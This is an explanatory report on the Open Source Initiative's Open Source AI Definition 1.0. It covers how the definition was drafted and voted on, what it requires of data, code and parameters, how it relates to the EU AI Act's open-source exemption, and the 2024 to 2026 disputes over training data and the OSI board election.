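# The OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0 and the EU AI Act's open-source exemption

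## Open source and the AI Act before the definition (1998 to mid-2024)

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) is a set of criteria for deciding which AI systems count as open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that has maintained the equivalent definition for software since the late 1990s, published version 1.0 in October 2024. A few months earlier, the European Union had adopted the AI Act, a law that places duties on those who develop AI and put it on the European market. The Act exempts some developers from some duties if they release their work under a "free and open-source licence", a phrase it does not define. Whether the OSI's definition could be used to interpret that phrase depends partly on what "open source" meant before either text existed.

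### Open source as a rule for software

*Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) dates the beginnings of open source practice to the 1950s, when users of early commercial computers had direct access to source code and developers wrote it together. The free software movement emerged in the 1980s to promote this way of working, as more programs became proprietary and their owners withheld the source code. The movement wanted everyone to have the "four freedoms" to use, study, modify and share software. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* makes access to source code a precondition for studying and changing a program. The term "open source" came later, from people who wanted the same practices without the movement's political connotations, which put off the software industry. They set up the OSI in 1998 to promote the term, maintain a definition of it and approve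 licences.

The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source Definition* (2006) has ten criteria, derived from the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-built operating system. Most of them concern the licence, which must permit modified versions and must not discriminate against persons or groups. The licence also must not prohibit use in a particular field, such as business or genetic research, or forbid selling the software as part of a larger distribution.

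One criterion requires the program to include source code in the "preferred form" for modification, meaning the version a programmer would choose to work from when changing the program. Deliberately scrambled code does not qualify, nor does the intermediate output of a translator. Computers run compiled code, which people can read only with great effort, so permission to modify a program is of little use to someone who has only the compiled version. The test is easy to apply to most software, which is open source if the developer posts the source code under an approved licence.

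### The parts of a trained model

A large language model does not have source code in quite this sense. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, often billions of numbers that a training program adjusts automatically as it processes data. Paris and colleagues argue that the software definition does not readily apply to AI, partly because code and data together generate the weights. The materials behind a model fall into five parts, each of which lets a user do something different.

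- Training data is the text, images or other examples from which the model learned. A user who has it can look for private, copyrighted or biased material, and can remove or replace some of it before training again.
- Data-processing code collects, filters and reformats the raw material. It shows what the developer threw away, and it lets a user prepare new data in the same manner.
- Training code sets out the model's architecture and the procedure that adjusts its parameters. Given data and enough computing power, a user can repeat the training or change how it works.
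- Parameters are the result of training. A user can run them on a private machine, or fine-tune them, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of new examples.
- Inference code loads the parameters and produces the output. Without it, or a compatible substitute, the parameters are a file of numbers.

Chat models usually go through a further round of training, instruction tuning, which has its own data and yields its own parameters.

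The preferred form for modifying a model depends on the modification. Someone adapting a model to answer legal questions would normally start with the parameters and fine-tune them. To find out why the model handles a dialect badly, and to correct a filter that discarded most of the examples, the same person would need the data and the processing code. Like compiled software, parameters are produced by a machine and unreadable to people, but they are far easier to adapt, which leaves room for disagreement over what else a developer has to release. Paris and colleagues hold that the four freedoms require documentation and training data as well as code and weights. They also point out that even full disclosure would not put everyone in the developer's position, because few organisations can afford to train a highly capable model.

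### What the AI Act exempts

Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, finds the AI Act's first general open-source exemption in the European Parliament's amendments of June 2023, two years after the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law. That version covered AI components under free and open-source licences but excluded "foundation models", the large models that others adapt to many tasks. In September 2023 Meta, the developer of the Llama models, asked legislators to delete the exclusion and to extend the relief to "similarly permissive licences". The final Act nearly granted the first request but not the second. It gives relief to general-purpose AI models, the category that replaced foundation models, unless they pose systemic risk. Kazeeva suspects that lobbying by large technology companies influenced the outcome, but her evidence, which consists of counts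 of meetings and a resemblance between texts, does not establish this. She also suggests that the exemption's late arrival may explain why nobody defined its central term.

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four provisions that contain exemptions. Article 2(12) appears to be the broadest. It exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, where "systems" means finished applications rather than the models inside them. The exemption does not cover high-risk systems, practices prohibited by Article 5, or systems under Article 50, which sets transparency duties for things like chatbots and deepfakes. These exceptions include much of what the Act regulates. Orrick's law firm briefing *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exemption "surprisingly limited" and reports that when clients ask whether the Act applies to open-source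 projects, the answer is often yes.

Article 25(4) requires a company that builds a high-risk system to agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information and technical help they will provide. Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, such as the maintainer of a small software library, need not sign these agreements, but the exception does not cover general-purpose models. It remains in the European Commission's *Article 25*, which incorporates amendments up to July 2026. The European Commission's *Recital 89* encourages developers of exempt components to publish model cards and data sheets, which are short standard documents on a model or dataset.

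In the rest of this report, "the open-source exemption" means the relief for general-purpose models in Articles 53(2) and 54(6). Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must meet two conditions to qualify. The licence must let others access, use, modify and distribute the model. The provider must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information on its architecture and usage. The exemption affects the provider's duties as follows.

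| Duty | Provision | Effect of the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, for the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on request | 53(1)(a) | Falls away |
| Information for companies that build the model into their own systems | 53(1)(b) | Falls away |
| An authorised representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | 54 | Falls away |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | 53(1)(c) | Remains |
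| A public summary of training content | 53(1)(d) | Remains |
| Cooperation with the Commission and national authorities | 53(3) | Remains |

A model with systemic risk gets none of this relief, however open it is. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The Commission can also classify models below that threshold as having systemic risk.

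Recital 104 of the AI Act explains why providers of exempt open-source models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content. Releasing a model under an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the provider respected copyright. Legislators evidently expected some models to qualify for the exemption with their data undisclosed, whereas the OSAID requires a detailed account of the data.

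Kazeeva thinks the exemption is worth very little, except to providers outside the EU, who no longer need a representative there. She argues that developers would have to publish most of the information in the exempted documentation anyway to satisfy the OSAID. This is true of developers who satisfy it, but the Act does not require them to, so the exemption helps most the providers who disclose least. A company that publishes only its weights and a short description of the architecture does not have to document for regulators how it obtained and selected its data, how it trained the model, or how much computing power and energy it used.

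### The undefined phrase

All four provisions depend on the phrase "free and open-source licence". The French data protection authority, CNIL, noted in *In depth analysis open source practices in artificial intelligence* (2024) that open source AI lacked a definition, and pointed to recital 102 as the nearest substitute. Recitals guide how an EU law is interpreted but are not binding.

Recital 102 describes a licence under which people can openly share software, data and models, and can freely access, use, modify and redistribute them. It then links high levels of transparency to publishing the three items listed in Article 53(2). Its last sentence says that a licence counts as free and open-source "also when" it lets users run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the material on condition that they credit the original provider and keep identical or comparable terms. Kazeeva finds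 this confusing because "also when" could mean that such a licence is an alternative to publishing the three items, whereas Article 53(2) requires both an open licence and publication. A simpler reading is that the last sentence clarifies that two common conditions, crediting the provider and keeping the same terms, do not disqualify a licence.

The Open Source Definition forbids restrictions on fields of use, but the Act refers to "usage" without adding "for any purpose". A responsible AI licence (RAIL), which lets anyone use and share a model but forbids listed harmful uses, clearly fails the OSI's rule for software. Under the Act's wording alone its status was debatable, and the Commission did not address the question until its 2025 guidelines. The Act also does not explain what "information on the model architecture" means, so a provider could not tell from the text whether a few paragraphs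 would be enough or whether the information had to include code.

The Act is stricter than the OSI about monetisation. According to *Recital 103*, components that a provider sells or otherwise monetises should not benefit from the open-source exceptions. Monetisation includes paid technical support and the use of personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Transactions between microenterprises do not count, nor does simply posting a component on an open repository. Since the Open Source Definition has always allowed commercial sale, a developer could meet all its criteria and still lose the exemption by charging for support.

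### Openwashing and the 2024 survey

Companies have a reason to use a term loosely when it carries legal benefits but has no definition. Openwashing, modelled on "greenwashing", means calling a product open while withholding what people expect an open product to include. The practice is older than generative AI. Paris and colleagues mention earlier misuse of "open" for software and data. In AI, openwashing usually means marketing an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, as open source without disclosing its training data or training code.

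*Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) was the most detailed attempt before the OSAID to measure how open generative AI systems were. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, two language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, surveyed 40 text generators and 6 image generators whose makers described them as open, and graded each on 14 dimensions. For text generators, five dimensions covered the availability of code, data and weights, six covered documentation, and three covered access and licensing. Each grade was open (1 point), partial (0.5) or closed (0), and they ranked the systems by total score. They relied only on what the makers had published. Outsiders could propose grades with evidence, which an expert then reviewed.

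Liesenfeld and Dingemanse illustrated their method by comparing two models that their makers called open source. BigScience, a research collaboration, released the code for training, fine-tuning and running BloomZ. It also described the model's data at length, named the dataset used for instruction tuning and published peer-reviewed papers. Meta released scripts for running Llama 2 but no training code, and described the pre-training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. It reported using over a million human comparisons for fine-tuning but did not release them, and it required users to fill in a form to get the weights. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse concluded that only BloomZ had a substantial claim to be called open source and that Llama 2 was "at best" open-weight.

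BloomZ would not have passed the OSI's software test either. Its code had a standard open-source licence, but its weights had a RAIL, which restricts use. The survey gave both kinds of licence full marks, so its verdict depends on disclosure and not on the freedom to use a model for any purpose, which the OSI treats as essential.

Among the text generators, OLMo Instruct from the Allen Institute for AI, BloomZ and LLM360's AmberChat ranked highest. Roughly the bottom third offered weights and little else. Models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere ranked low, and most models in the bottom half came with only generic descriptions of their data. Among the image generators, only Stable Diffusion stood out as open, which had allowed outsiders to audit its training data and find legal problems and abusive content. The ranking depends on weighting all dimensions equally, so a peer-reviewed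 paper counts as much as the entire training dataset. The researchers also admitted that their grading of data was superficial, and noted that even the developers of the most open models described their data without sharing it directly. This seems inconsistent with their praise of the top-ranked developers for making training data available.

Their main warning was that if the law looked only at the licence, a provider could release just the weights, the least intelligible part of a model, under an OSI-approved licence and collect the benefits. Almost half of the text generators looked open when judged by their weights alone, but only a handful would have passed a test based on instruction tuning. They compared the danger to fair trade coffee, a grassroots standard that, in their account, Starbucks and Nestlé had co-opted and diluted. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming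 AI Policy*, later described the same incentive in economic terms. They cite estimates that compliance with the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, and they list the open-source exemptions among the provisions a firm could exploit while keeping to the letter of the law. They had found little documented evidence of firms doing so yet.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse worked from a February 2024 text of the Act and described the training-content summary as a requirement open providers would face in place of full documentation. The adopted Act requires that summary from every provider of a general-purpose model, open or not. To qualify for the exemption, a provider must use an open licence and publish the model's weights and some information about it. But it doesn't have to publish training data or training code, so an open-weight model under a permissive licence can qualify,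 much as they feared. They proposed scoring models on many dimensions and, where a regulator needs a yes or no, setting a cutoff on the total score. Someone would still have to choose the cutoff and decide how much each dimension counts. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse expected companies to lobby for whichever dimensions were easiest to satisfy.

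## How version 1.0 was drafted and what it requires (2023 to October 2024)

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) began with podcasts and panel discussions in 2022. By its own account, its main aim was to work out what the "preferred form" for modification means for AI. In early 2023 it proposed finishing the definition in 2025, but its partner organisations all thought this was too slow. Companies were already misusing the term "open source AI", and the partners feared that EU regulators would write their own definition without consulting the community. The OSI's board therefore set a deadline of October 2024. It also required the definition to have support from people who develop, deploy, use or are affected by AI, and to come with examples of existing systems that met it.

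After further consultations and 18 webinars, the OSI launched the public drafting process in October 2023 at All Things Open, a conference in Raleigh, North Carolina. It hired the firm Do Big Good to run the process as "co-design", which means drafting a text with the people it will affect. Workshops in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa adapted the four freedoms to AI, and version 1.0 kept their wording. The OSI counted more than 50 volunteers from about 30 countries. Its later *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) gives over 100 participants from 27 countries.

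### The working groups' votes

In February 2024 the OSI set up four working groups, with a little over 30 members in all, to decide which parts of a system a developer must release. Each group analysed one system that its makers called open: Meta's Llama 2, BigScience's BLOOM, the Pythia models from the non-profit EleutherAI, or OpenCV, a computer vision library. Members voted on whether people need each component to use, study, modify and share the system.

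Mer Joyce of Do Big Good added up each component's votes across all groups and all four freedoms, then compared the total with the average. The *Report on working group recommendations* (2024) lists inference code, training code, model architecture and parameters as "required" and data-processing code as "likely required". It lists training datasets as only "maybe required", meaning their total fell between the average and one and a half times the average.

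In September 2024, a critic posting as samj recounted the votes and shared the results on the Open Source Initiative (OSI) forum, in a thread that opened with the OSI's *We heard you*. The recount and the original count differ for training datasets.

| Votes that training datasets are required to | Use | Study | Modify | Share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 group | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
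| Pythia group | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| OpenCV group | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| BLOOM group | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| All groups, samj's recount | 6 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 28 |
| All groups, OSI's count | 1 | 13 | 6 | 0 | 20 |

The gap probably arose because the Llama 2 group, which included two Meta employees, could also cast votes of minus one, which cancelled out votes from the other groups. The OSI called this an oversight and said that removing the minus votes did not change the result. Samj's own figures support that claim. They average about 20 votes per component, so 28 votes still falls in the "maybe" band.

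Adding up votes across the four freedoms was a more serious flaw, because it favoured components needed for all four over components needed for only one. Most of the votes for training data came from members who thought it necessary for studying a system, a freedom the definition is supposed to guarantee along with the other three. The wording of the questions may also have affected the votes. The *Report from BLOOM working group* defined "modify" as getting a different output from the same input, including by fine-tuning, which people can do without the original data.

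Draft 0.0.6, published in March 2024, required only the components rated "likely required" or higher. Joyce explained that votes dropped sharply between data-processing code and datasets. The OSI later called the cutoff arbitrary and said it was a way to produce a hypothesis to test. Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist in the Llama 2 group who had voted to require training data, said the votes were evenly split and that the OSI should not present the outcome as consensus. Stefano Maffulli, the OSI's executive director, agreed that there had been no consensus.

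### Which models passed

The hypothesis was that a definition could do without training datasets and still keep out models that were open in name only. The OSI wanted Pythia to qualify even though its dataset faced a copyright challenge in the United States, and it wanted Llama, Grok and Phi to fail. Volunteers reviewed 13 systems, mostly in May 2024, using drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, published alongside version 1.0, gives these results:

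- Pythia, OLMo, LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder, and Google's T5 passed.
- BLOOM, BigCode's StarCoder2 and Falcon, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, would probably pass if their developers changed the licences or other legal terms.
- Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible terms, or both.

The definition requires more than an open-source licence for the model. Mistral had released models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, but the reviewers rejected Mixtral because its data-processing code was not available under an OSI-approved licence.

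These results are weak evidence that the definition works. Joyce's *Initial Report on Definition Validation* (2024) describes reviewers searching repositories, papers and blog posts for licences they often could not find, and most never finished their reviews. LLM360 assessed its own models. The assessment of Falcon also changed. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, written while the reviews were under way, included it among the models that would fail whatever their licence because they did not share information about their data.

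The reviewers also did not try to rebuild a model from its documentation, although every draft they used set that as the standard. A forum participant asked whether validation covered this and was told that developers who released all the listed components were assumed to have provided enough information. The respondent conceded that the OSI could not properly test this assumption while reviewers could not find the components.

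Maffulli also concluded from the exercise that developers who released their training and data-processing code released their datasets too. If that pattern held, requiring the code would lead to the release of most of the data without a rule about data. But the pattern came from only a handful of models, and a company could still publish its code without releasing its data.

The OSI's FAQ describes the results as a learning exercise and "not certifications of any kind". The OSI will review licences and other legal terms, as it does for software, but not individual AI systems. Developers therefore must judge for themselves whether their models comply, and others can dispute their judgement.

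### How the data clause changed

The Open Source Initiative announced draft 0.0.9 in August 2024 and described training data as "a benefit, not a requirement". The draft required enough detail about the data for a skilled person to recreate a substantially equivalent system "using the same or similar data". It gave examples of what this "would include", such as the datasets used, their provenance and the methods for labelling and cleaning them. A developer could argue that some of the examples were unnecessary.

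The first release candidate, published in early October, made the examples mandatory. Developers now had to describe all their training data, list the data that was publicly available and the data others could obtain from third parties, and say where to find both. The Open Source Initiative also required the code to be complete and removed the words "using the same or similar data". That deletion probably made little practical difference, because the clause still allowed training data that outsiders could not obtain, and anyone rebuilding such a model would still need a substitute. The second candidate changed "a detailed description" of the data to "the complete description", in response to comments from reviewers at Samsung and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Version 1.0 kept that data clause word for word.

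These changes gave outsiders much more information about the data and a way to get any data that was public or for sale, but they did not oblige the developer to release any. In *The Open Source AI Definition RC1 is available for comments*, the Open Source Initiative admitted that it had failed to make clear the basic requirement that "if you can share the ..." It promised to look for a better way to express this in the second candidate, but neither that candidate nor version 1.0 contains such a rule.

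While the release candidates were out for comment, 18 experts from 15 countries met in Paris to discuss how developers should design, license and govern training datasets. The Open Source Initiative (2025) included their recommendations in a white paper, which favours "data commons" with shared governance over relying on fully open data alone. The OSI treated this work as separate from the definition and did not wait for it.

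The nine board members present in Raleigh on 27 October 2024 approved version 1.0 without recorded opposition, according to minutes from the Open Source Initiative (2024). They had the text, evidence of support, a record of objections and a report on the process. The OSI announced the definition at All Things Open the next day. In its press release, Mozilla's head of AI strategy praised the requirement that a skilled person be able to recreate the system "using the same or similar data", although the OSI had deleted that phrase weeks earlier.

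### The text of version 1.0

The Open Source Initiative's definition opens with four freedoms. These let people use, modify and share the system for any purpose, and use it without asking permission. Licences that forbid particular uses therefore fail, which is why BLOOM did not pass. To exercise these freedoms, people need the preferred form for modification, which for machine learning consists of Data Information, Code and Parameters.

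Data Information must be detailed enough for "a skilled person" to "build a substantially equivalent system". The OSI's FAQ explains that a skilled person is someone with the current knowledge, experience and competence for the task. The definition does not explain "substantially equivalent", so it is unclear whether a rebuilt model would have to match the original's test scores, its behaviour or only its general abilities. It can hardly have to be identical, since the OSI itself points out that even a model's creators struggle to repeat a training run exactly. Whatever the standard means, Data Information must include three things:

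1. A complete description of all training data, including any that the developer cannot share. It must disclose where the data came from, its scope and characteristics, how the developer obtained and selected it, and how it was labelled, processed and filtered.
2. A list of all publicly available training data and where to obtain it.
3. A list of any training data that others can get from third parties, free or paid, with directions for getting it.

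Code means the complete source code for training and running the system. It must fully specify how the developer processed and filtered the data and trained the system. If the developer used them, the code includes the training settings, the validation and testing code, the tokeniser (which splits text into the units a model reads) and the code that searched for good settings. A developer who publishes only inference code, as Meta did with Llama 2, does not meet this requirement.

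Parameters are the weights and other configuration settings. Under the definition, a release "might include" checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training, and the final state of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. The code examples are instead listed under "must include", so the final weights appear to be enough.

Code needs an OSI-approved licence, while Data Information and Parameters need "OSI-approved terms". The OSI chose the looser word because it is not settled whether copyright covers parameters, and a licence may be unnecessary or the wrong legal instrument. In its FAQ, the OSI still asks for an explicit statement that the parameters are freely available. Any terms must protect all four freedoms, but developers may require others to release modified versions under the same terms, as some software licences do.

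The same requirements apply to a developer who releases only part of a system. "Open Source models" and "Open Source weights" must come with the Data Information and code used to produce the parameters. If a company releases the weights alone, the OSI's definition treats the result as an open-weight model rather than an open-source one, however permissive the licence.

### Four classes of data

The OSI's FAQ sorts training data into four classes by what the law allows people to do with it. Draft 0.0.9 came with only three, and the OSI added the fourth, obtainable data, with the first release candidate. The FAQ and the definition differ only on open data.

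| Class | Meaning | Duty in the FAQ | Duty in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone may copy, keep, modify and reshare it | Share it | Describe it, and list where to get it if it is available from a public source or third party |
| Public | Others can inspect it for as long as it stays available | Disclose where to get it | Describe it and list where to get it |
| Obtainable | Others can get it, possibly for a fee | Disclose where to get it | Describe it and list where to get it |
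| Unshareable | The developer cannot share it for a reason it can explain, such as privacy | Describe it in detail | Describe it completely |

The duty to release shareable data appears in the FAQ, not in the definition. This matters most for data that a developer created and could lawfully publish but has kept to itself. Such data is neither publicly available nor obtainable from a third party, so the definition requires only a description of it. The FAQ is not among the documents listed in the minutes as presented to the board. It is also inconsistent, since one answer includes "all legally shareable data" in the preferred form and another denies that training data is necessarily part of it. In 2025 the OSI summarised the definition as requiring the complete training data, or detailed information where distribution is impossible. This is a fair summary of the FAQ, but it is stricter than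 the definition the board adopted.

### An example: a hospital's model

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patient records, a crawl of public web pages and medical articles bought from a publisher. The model drafts discharge letters, and the hospital wants to call it open source AI.

Because the patient records are unshareable, the hospital can keep them private. But it must describe them completely: which departments and years they cover, what kinds of patients and documents they include, how staff selected them, who labelled the diagnoses, and how the hospital removed names and filtered out unusable records. The OSI's FAQ uses a similar case to explain that the description should be detailed enough for another hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

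The hospital must describe the web crawl and identify where others can get it. If it used an archived crawl, it would need to name the archive and the exact release. If it collected the pages itself, it would need to list their addresses. It does not have to host a copy. The OSI acknowledges that some pages will disappear, which is a weakness, but the description is meant to remain useful when the links no longer work.

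The hospital must also describe the purchased articles and say who sells them. It does not have to buy copies for anyone else, and the definition does not limit the price. A researcher who cannot afford the collection would have to work from the description.

For all three sources, the hospital must publish the code that processed and filtered the data, including any program it used to remove patients' names, along with the training and inference code. It must also release the parameters. The definition allows developers to withhold data they cannot share, but it has no such exception for parameters, so the model would not qualify if the hospital withheld them for fear that the model had memorised details from patient records.

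Suppose doctors at the hospital also wrote 5,000 fictional discharge letters for training. The letters contain no patient data, and the hospital owns the rights to them. They are easy to share and would be useful to anyone modifying the model. According to the FAQ, the hospital must publish them, but under the definition it could describe them and keep them private.

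## The dispute over training data (2024 to 2026)

Under version 1.0, a hospital that trains a model on patient records can keep the records private and still call the model open source. Critics attacked this within days of the OSI's announcement. They agreed with the OSI that Meta's Llama models did not deserve the label, but they thought no model deserved it if its developer withheld the training data.

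### Whether training data is source code

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, argued that training data is a neural network's source code because it is "how the model gets programmed". Programmers write the code that determines what ordinary software does, but a model learns most of its behaviour from examples. On this view, the parameters are only compiled output. One reader commented that calling published weights open source was like using the term for any free program released without its code.

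The OSI instead takes "source" to mean the preferred form for modification, which depends on what developers work from when they change a model, not on what gave the model its behaviour. According to Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), the developers who advised the OSI said that the data itself was not the preferred form. Open Future is a European think tank that had organised a workshop on training data with the OSI.

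The two tests give the same result for most software, because programmers change a program by editing the code that determines its behaviour. They can give different results for models, and choosing between them is partly a decision about what "source" should mean. But the OSI's own test does not clearly support its conclusion, because the preferred form for modifying a model depends on the modification. Fine-tuning starts from the parameters, while correcting a bad data filter requires the training data.

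The OSI's advisers were also less united than Open Future suggests, since some working group members voted that people need the datasets to modify a system. The OSI's position is stronger in practice, because retraining a large model costs so much that most modifications start from the parameters.

Schneier also complained that the definition allows secret training data and "mechanisms". Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, replied under the post two days later that developers must release the weights, the code and "all the data that one can legally share". Maffulli was right about the mechanisms, since the definition requires the complete training code, but wrong about the data, because the duty to release it appears only in the OSI's FAQ.

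Schneier accepted the OSI's point that developers often cannot share medical records and Indigenous knowledge. He suggested calling models trained on such data "open weights". That name would put a hospital that publishes its code and fully describes its data in the same category as a company that releases only parameters.

### Studying and reproducing a model

Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software projects, had a different complaint. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (2024), he argued that the public cannot reproduce the process of building a model unless developers disclose and license their training sets. The OSI answers that open source has never required reproducibility. This is true of the software definition, since none of its ten criteria requires that users be able to compile an identical copy.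 Exact reproduction would also be an unreasonable standard for AI, since even a model's creators struggle with it.

Anyone with a program's source code can usually compile a version that works the same way, but someone with only a description of a dataset must first assemble a substitute. The OSI never tested whether a system trained on such a substitute would be "substantially equivalent" to the original, as the definition requires.

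Withholding data also limits the freedom to study a model. The hospital can state that it removed patients' names, but outsiders cannot confirm from a description that its program caught them all. In 2025 the Open Source Initiative listed checks that developers need to make before building on someone else's model, including checks for bias, copyright problems and data poisoning (tampering with training examples to plant a flaw). A description helps with some of these checks. For instance, it might show that most of the records came from one city. But finding a few hundred poisoned documents requires access to the training data.

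This objection applies only to data that outsiders cannot get. A model trained on a public archive would be almost fully open to study, but much of the hospital's model would not be.

### How high to set the bar

Kuhn blamed the lack of a data requirement on the OSI's decision to publish only a definition that at least one existing system could meet. In his view, this gave too much influence to those who would profit if the OSI declared their systems open source.

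The OSI did fit the definition to existing models, since it set out to include Pythia and exclude Llama. The evidence that companies benefited is weaker. Of the models that passed, only Google's T5 came from a large technology company. Meta rejected the definition, although two of its employees had served in a working group. According to Joomla Community Magazine's *The Future of Open Source AI*, OSI staff told a meeting in February 2025 that they had also heard the opposite criticism, that the definition was too restrictive because no major commercial release met it.

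The OSI defends its choice on legal grounds. Patients may let a hospital train a model on their records without agreeing to their publication. EU copyright law lets developers train on copyrighted works but gives them no right to redistribute those works. Copyright also varies between countries, and the OSI cites the Italian state's copyright on the statue of David. Large datasets inevitably contain some copyrighted material, so under a strict rule a model could lose its open-source status whenever someone found a protected work in its data. Open Future agrees that openly licensed material is too scarce and not varied enough to train large models on alone.

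The strength of these arguments depends on what "open data" means. Few models would qualify if every item needed an open licence, and the copyright challenge to Pythia's dataset suggests that even Pythia might fail. A rule that only required developers to publish the data for inspection would exclude far fewer. During the 2024 reviews, Maffulli noticed that developers who released their training and data-processing code also released their datasets, so most of the models that passed would probably have met this weaker rule. But their developers would have taken a legal risk, because publishing a dataset redistributes any copyrighted text in it, and the hospital could not have complied without publishing its patients' records.

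The supply of open data has since grown. In its 2025 report, the OSI pointed to the Common Pile, an open dataset from EleutherAI, and to the Allen Institute's OLMo project, which it credited with training models entirely on open datasets. These examples weaken the claim that an open-data rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche, at least for language models. They do not help developers of medical models, whose data will stay private.

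### Whether the OSI moved too soon

Kuhn also thought that the OSI should have waited. He wrote that the original Open Source Definition appeared at least twelve years after industry had widely adopted programs such as the GNU C Compiler, and that an independent project, Debian, had developed most of the definition. In 2024 the OSI had only a few large language models to examine. It had also left out the novelists, painters and musicians whose work ends up in training sets.

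He considered publicly available, freely licensed training data the ideal, but he was not certain that users' freedom required it. He expected a good answer to take at least a decade, and he wanted the OSI to call its text "recommendations" in the meantime. His uncertainty is a good reason not to treat version 1.0 as final, and also a reason to doubt critics who are already sure that training data is source code.

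Supporters of the OSI thought that waiting was riskier, because companies were already misusing the term "open source" and the EU had written it into law. All Things Open's *For the good of us all* called version 1.0 the "most prudent next step". Kuhn replied that the OSI could not stop Meta from misusing the term anyway, because it had never secured a trademark on it.

The definition has no legal force, but Open Future took Meta's public disagreement with it as a sign that it was putting pressure on companies. Meta kept the open source label and maintained that there was "no single" definition of open source AI. Joomla Community Magazine's account of the February 2025 meeting lists restrictions that the OSI found in Llama's terms. They ruled out certain applications, set extra commercial conditions based on user numbers and could exclude people in the EU from some multimodal models, which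 handle images as well as text. Because of these restrictions, Llama would fail the OSI's test whatever the definition said about data.

The news site FOSS Force (2025) interviewed two early critics shortly before the definition's first anniversary, and neither had changed their mind. Bruce Perens, who co-founded the OSI and created the original Open Source Definition, said that the OSI had hoped to reduce openwashing and was still complaining about it a year later. He added that most AI vendors did not accept the OSI's authority. This shows that the definition had not stopped openwashing, though it may still have had some effect.

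Amanda Brock, a former OSI board member, runs OpenUK, which promotes open technology in Britain and avoids the term "open source AI" wherever it can. She argued that the OSI definition had encouraged rival ones, such as the definitions of open source AI and open source software in a Meta-sponsored report. Her explanation of Meta's behaviour is doubtful, because the company was asking EU legislators to extend the exemption to "similarly permissive licences" in 2023, a year before version 1.0 appeared.

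Other free software organisations were slower to take a position. Kuhn reported that some people from Debian were trying to check the OSI's authority. One Debian developer, who had failed to persuade the OSI to change its mind, asked colleagues whether the project should vote on how its own guidelines apply to AI, but was not speaking for Debian. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for the four freedoms, had not taken a position on the definition by early 2025, according to Joomla Community Magazine.

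### Tiers and other names

Open Future thought the OSI had made the right choice for developers but should not have called the result "open source". It would have reserved that term for models whose training data carries an open licence, and used another for models that meet only the OSI's requirements. The hospital could then get credit for its disclosures without implying that its data was open.

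Open Future also explained that advocates of open data were unhappy because they value freely available knowledge for its own sake and feared developers would conclude from the definition that they could be open without sharing data. It argued that the effect of a stricter rule on how much data is released depends on whether there is an "openness gap", meaning data that developers could share openly but do not. The hospital's 5,000 fictional discharge letters would be an example. Open Future thought the OSI could at least have mentioned open data as one way to meet the definition's transparency requirement.

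Another option is to grade models by openness. Data sharing is one of the main differences between the three tiers of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework. Maffulli rejects this approach for the term "open source", which he treats as a threshold. For example, Linux and BSD, two families of operating systems, have different kinds of licence, but both are open source.

Mozilla has supported both approaches. Its head of AI strategy praised version 1.0 in 2024, and in August 2026 Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* promoted a framework that treats openness as a gradient. The framework, published in *Communications of the ACM*, grew out of a 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers, builders and policy experts. It describes the openness of data, code, weights and documentation separately and, by design, sets no standard for how open a system should be. Brock would also judge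 each component separately, applying existing definitions to software and data and adding a new one only for models.

These schemes describe a model more accurately than a single label can, but they don't settle which models should get the label. A regulator deciding which tier to exempt would face the same argument over training data.

### The 2025 board election

Kuhn announced in his October 2024 post that he would run for the OSI's board to get the definition repealed and republished as recommendations. He ran in early 2025 on a joint platform with Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat and a former OSI director. A petition quoted by FOSS Force called repeal the most significant of their four proposals. According to FOSS Force, another opponent of the definition sought a different seat to avoid weakening Kuhn's chances, but the OSI rejected his late application.

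The platform conflicted with an agreement that the OSI requires its directors to sign. Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election* reported that the agreement requires directors to "support publicly all Board decisions", including those they opposed in meetings. Fontana called this a "self-imposed gag order". Kuhn (2025) wrote in *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results* that the OSI gave the two men 47 hours to sign, after voting closed but before it announced the results. The board's chair had earlier told candidates that they would have to sign only if they won.

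The Open Source Initiative's *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025) reported that the OSI had excluded three candidates from the count because two had not signed the current agreement and one had returned it late. The petition identified the three as Kuhn, Fontana and Bentley Hensel. Kuhn says he and Fontana did sign, but with some clauses struck out. Both accounts could be accurate if the OSI did not accept an altered agreement as a signed one.

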